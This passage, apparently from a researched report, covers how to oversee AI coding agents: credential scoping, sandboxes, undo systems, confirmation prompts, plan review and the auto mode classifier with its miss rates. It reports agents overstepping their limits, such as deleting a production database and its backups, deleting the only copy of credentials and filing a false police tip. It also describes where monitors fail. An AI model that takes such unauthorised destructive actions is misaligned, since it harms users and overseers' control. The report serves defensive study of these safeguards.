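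The number of uneventful jobs is also unknown. Suppose agents do 900,000 minor jobs and 100,000 important ones, and serious harm follows nine of the minor jobs and three of the important ones. Minor jobs then account for three-quarters of the incidents, and someone reading about them might conclude that minor jobs are especially dangerous. In fact, the rate is one in 100,000 for minor jobs and three in 100,000 for important ones. (Since only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, most small jobs presumably end without any such harm.)

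Counts from companies that sell protection need particular care. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI and data, so it benefits from a high number. Its list could be a useful source of cases to investigate, but it doesn't measure risk.

#### Was a lack of attention to blame?

Even if nobody was watching in most incidents, that wouldn't show that watching prevents harm. It depends on how often people watch when nothing goes wrong:

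R = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

R is the probability of harm in an unwatched job divided by the probability in a watched one, a is the share of harmful jobs that nobody watched, and b is the share of all jobs that nobody watched.

Suppose nobody was watching in 90% of the jobs that caused harm. If people leave 50% of all jobs unwatched, harm is nine times as likely in an unwatched job as in a watched one. If they leave 90% unwatched, harm is equally likely in both, and watching seems to make no difference. It might still help, because people may choose to watch the jobs that are most likely to go wrong. For minor jobs, we have no good estimate of the share left unwatched, either among harmful jobs or among all jobs.

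Excessive access could also explain much of the harm without any lapse of attention. The PocketOS database would have survived with nobody watching if the agent had been unable to delete it. An agent that could write only to the test folder could not have deleted the live stock-options files, even after following the junctions. In both cases, narrower access would have prevented the damage more reliably than a more attentive person, who would have had to recognise the mistake within seconds or spot it in an ordinary-looking command.

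Restricting the agent's credentials would not have prevented the false police tip, because the agent used a form that was open to everyone. To prevent it, Anthropic would have had to keep the agent off the live web, block it from submitting forms, or have someone read the tip before the agent sent it.

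## What makes checking follow an agent's access?

Checking follows an agent's access when the rules for checking depend on what an action can reach, however minor the user thinks the task is. The most dependable measures reduce the agent's access, since they work even if nobody is paying attention. Auto mode and similar systems block actions they identify as risky. They stop some harm that people would let through, but they also miss some.

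Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete old test files, and the agent starts looking for a way into the production database. What happens next depends on the measure:

| Measure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Credentials limited to the task | The agent finds no login for the database |
| A sandbox with no network | The agent can't connect to the database |
| Undo | The developer can restore the files, but can restore the database only from a backup the agent couldn't reach |
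| Confirmation for irreversible actions | A prompt about a database interrupts a job about test files |
| Plan review | Probably nothing, because the plan mentioned only test files |
| Rotating or auditing reviewers | Nothing that day, though a later audit might show that the developer approves everything |

### Limiting credentials to the task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tests a system that gives an agent a permission only if the employee's department is allowed to hold it, a classifier predicts from the task description that the job needs it, and company policy doesn't forbid combining it with the agent's other permissions. The user doesn't have to judge the risk, and a small job usually gets little access.

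The test used 600 invented tasks at a made-up company with 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. The classifier learned from 500 of the tasks and made predictions for the other 100. Granting every permission would carry 31 points of risk. Limits by department cut that by 27.9%, to about 22 points, and limits by both department and task cut it by 84.4%, to about 5.

The removals left 21% of tasks without at least one permission they needed. The paper had set 10% in advance as the most that a company could realistically accept. If an agent gets stuck on one job in five, its user has a good reason to restore broad access or approve every new request without reading it. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier cut the share of blocked tasks to 11%, but raised the share given a permission they didn't need from 23% to 42%.

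Larger models have the same difficulty. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, AuthBench, on which leading models withheld access that a task required and also granted access it didn't need.

Task-limited credentials also protect nothing if the agent can still use the old ones. The developer in the example would have to remove the production credentials from the laptop as well.

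### Containing and undoing mistakes

Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a sandbox can limit the damage from a bad command even if a person approved it, because the sandbox still applies when the command runs.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Restarting a server is a small job that needs this kind of access. A sandboxed command can still delete the folder the agent is working in, so the developer needs a copy elsewhere.

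The backup copy must be stored where the agent can't delete it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent at PocketOS deleted backups along with the production database.

#### Running a command before approving it

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that combines a sandbox with undo. Before each shell command, Caper saves the state of the agent's container. It then runs the command in the container with the network off and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

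This helps because the text of a command may not reveal its effects. The same command to clean and rebuild a project can delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on a build settings file.

The researchers used two benchmarks to measure how often tasks ended in harm. SABER contains 682 coding tasks in which an agent could cause harm while carrying out an ordinary request. YoloFS-Ext contains 102 tasks in which a tool does damage that its name doesn't suggest.

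| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Auto mode, with substitute models | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Caper also blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the YoloFS-Ext tasks. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the cost was about two cents per task.

The second benchmark favours Caper, because the researchers built it around harm that only shows when a command runs. The auto mode figures reflect auto mode's design more than the product itself, since the agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models. Caper also covers only shell commands, and it can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it turns the network off.

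The YoloFS results show that undo is not enough on its own, because the agent or a person still has to notice the mistake. YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a staging area and shows the agent a summary after each command, so the agent can reverse them. On the YoloFS-Ext tasks, the agent reversed something in 66 of 102 runs. Of the 36 runs where it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than having no approval at all, partly because nobody can take back a credential once an agent has sent it. YoloFS is also meant to have a person review the accumulated changes before they become permanent, and an attentive person might catch more mistakes.

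### Asking only when an action can't be undone

In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks an action and an ask rule forces a permission prompt, even in auto mode, because both rules apply before the classifier. An ask rule for commands that touch production works the same way whether the agent is fixing a typo or preparing a major release. Someone has to recognise the danger when writing the rule, but not again for every job.

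Claude Code has a built-in check that asks the user before deleting critical folders, such as the home directory. In a terminal session in auto mode, Claude Code refuses the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking, until the user sends a new message.

Asking people to approve fewer actions may also help them pay attention. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, so a person who confirmed only those would answer about one prompt per 125 actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, and all the dangerous ones were irreversible, that person would see one dangerous action in every 80 prompts, compared with one in 10,000 for someone who approved every action. People miss rare targets more often, so confirming only irreversible actions should make them more likely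 to catch the dangerous ones, although one in 80 is still rare.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Overeager Coding Agents* that asking helps. They gave agents 500 harmless tasks and counted the runs in which an agent did something the user hadn't authorised. In one task, the user wanted a folder tidied, and three of four agents also deleted the only copy of the production credentials.

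In OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In three frameworks that were more permissive and had their permission checks turned off, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Agents in OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than those in the other frameworks, so asking first didn't obviously reduce the work they finished. But the frameworks differ in many ways besides whether they ask before continuing, and the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

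Stating the limits in the request helped too. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, removing an explicit statement of what the agent could do raised Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. But the user has to think of the limits first, and people are less likely to do that for a job that seems trivial.

Agents don't reliably exercise this caution themselves. Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting old branches and restarting services. They varied whether the request was clear, whether it named a specific target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through shared systems. Warning signs of wide damage barely changed whether the agents went ahead. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

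### Reviewing plans and reviewers

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, but it normally can't edit the source until the user approves. People reject plans far more often than individual commands, which suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't show that reading them prevents harm.

A user also has to choose plan mode, unless the project makes it the default, and may not bother for a job that seems minor. And the agent writes its plan before it runs into any obstacles. The PocketOS agent deleted the database after running into a credential mismatch, which a plan probably wouldn't have mentioned. Plans would be more useful if they had to list the systems and credentials the agent expected to use, and if the agent had to stop before using any others.

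Rotation and audits are meant to keep reviewers attentive. Yu and colleagues, who found that experienced reviewers approve more of agents' work, suggest three measures:

- limiting how many of the agents' changes any one person reviews;
- having someone recheck long runs of approvals;
- showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, next to the defects that turned up later.

They tested none of these. Rotation should help if repetition dulls attention, but it also brings in reviewers who know the code less well.

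*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work. If a reviewer misses one, the company can offer them a break or more training. Planted errors would also make dangerous commands less rare, which might improve attention by itself. But this is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to judge performance. A company would also need roughly 100 planted commands in each period to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, the change Anthropic saw among its testers.

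### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the most widely available attempt to check actions without relying on the user. Anthropic documents a fixed order for each action:

1. Claude Code applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules.
2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the folder where the agent is working. There are exceptions. Edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, get a further check, and the first time the agent reads a file outside the folder, the user gets a prompt.
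3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the action doesn't run.

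Claude Code suspends broad allow rules while auto mode is on because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's tests to run, still apply.

By default, the classifier blocks the agent from deploying to production, mass-deleting data in cloud storage, granting new permissions, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and sending sensitive data to outsiders. It allows routine work, such as installing software that the project already lists.

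These rules concern the action and its target, so they apply equally to small jobs. In the test-file example, the classifier should flag the agent when it starts searching for a login, and again if it tries to delete a database that it didn't create and the developer didn't mention.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decisions. Anthropic designed it to treat everything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. This default should suit minor jobs, which people probably describe briefly.

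### Does auto mode prevent more harm than manual approval?

Among flagged sessions, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested, but this comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

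These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of all sessions that its systems flagged in each mode. If there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. If the systems instead flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks.

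Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Even in manual mode, a person didn't necessarily approve every command, since about half of active command-line users had saved allow rules for shell commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the harmful actions appeared in an approval prompt.

Random assignment would solve both problems. Without it, Anthropic could at least report what share of all sessions in each mode involved harm, for similar kinds of work.

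### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

Two tests from earlier in 2026 found many more misses than the production comparison might suggest. In one, Anthropic tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped during Anthropic employees' work, and the classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then reported the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the reach of the action or the level of risk is not. When tested on these requests, auto mode failed to block 81.0% of unauthorised actions.

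The requests involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services or cleaning up build files. People could easily delegate any of these without much thought, so the result matters here even though the researchers deliberately made the requests ambiguous.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts behind the percentage. Agents took 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unauthorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of the unauthorised actions and let 115 through. The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without classifier review because version control can usually reverse them. The classifier reviewed and approved the other 64, so it missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it reviewed, or 70.3%.

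The remaining difference probably comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic examined the classifier's misses in its own test and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. AmPermBench consists entirely of requests that leave the extent of permission unclear, so it concentrates on this weakness. Ji, Li and colleagues also attribute the gap to the different workload and don't think the results contradict each other.

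The balance between misses and false alarms also differed between the tests. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, a quick filter missed 6.6% of the real cases of overreach and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more risk in return for fewer interruptions. On AmPermBench, auto mode missed far more and still blocked 19.8% of the actions users had authorised, so making it stricter would not be a simple fix.

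Automatic checks can also be more lenient with work that looks small, as people can. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when a request could affect only one object, compared with 77.6% when the request had the widest reach. It blocked 34.8% of authorised actions in high-risk settings, compared with 9.2% in low-risk ones.

#### Do the results still apply?

Both tests predate the current version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After changes of this kind, its miss rate in adversarial tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't the miss rate on real traffic.

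In August the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's study of testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous. The October tests of Caper used other models. None of these results shows how the current version handles vague requests for small tasks, where AmPermBench found most of the problems.

Whether a miss rate is acceptable depends on who would otherwise be checking. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that auto mode is far safer than "the average human reviewer" for the main risks the company worries about. Anthropic's engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. They intended it mainly for people who would otherwise turn the checks off.

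### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues object to badly designed prompts, but they also argue that using agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. People who supervise an automated system get less practice at the work, so they are less ready to step in when the system fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the problem worse because they produce more than anyone can follow, and because the same person has to use and supervise the agent.

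They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired people approve work too easily, and if developers train their systems on those approvals, the systems learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that people can skim.

Auto mode could fit this pattern. A developer who hasn't read a command in weeks may get a prompt only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row. The developer then has to make a decision that may be harder than most, while out of practice.

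One reply is that approving each action was already a weak safeguard. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so removing most prompts loses little protection. This is a good answer to the worry about harm today, but it only partly answers the worry about skill, because even a poor check might keep developers familiar with what agents do. People who click through prompts without reading them probably learn very little, though.

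Most of the evidence for lost skill comes from other activities, such as writing essays with AI and operating older automation. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure whether developers who stop approving commands become worse at recognising dangerous ones. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, let software handle checks that don't, and group related actions into one review. They would add regular practice without AI, breaks, and rewards for careful review. Auto mode supplies the automatic checks, but employers would have to provide the rest.

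### Who decides what counts as high-stakes?

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. This is sensible because auto mode misses some dangerous actions, but it still leaves users to judge which changes are high-stakes. A developer who only wants old test files deleted has no reason to think the task could affect production.

An organisation can avoid this by turning the advice into a rule. It could require agents to ask before running any command that touches production, or store production credentials separately and release them only after a second person agrees. Either rule would apply even to jobs that seemed trivial. Separate credentials are the stronger protection, because rules that make an agent ask match only the text of a command. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a scheme for security teams, similarly sets how independently an AI may act for each kind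 of action, such as reading data, sending e-mail or deleting records.

Official guidance uses different criteria. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override, and mostly defines high risk by a system's purpose, such as hiring. Ji, Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark using an access-control model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose criteria are who is asking, the action, the object and the environment, but not the importance of the job.

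The 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies bases its advice on both the task and the agent's access. Deleting old test files would qualify as a low-risk task, but the guidance would still weigh against having an agent do it on a laptop where it could reach the production database.
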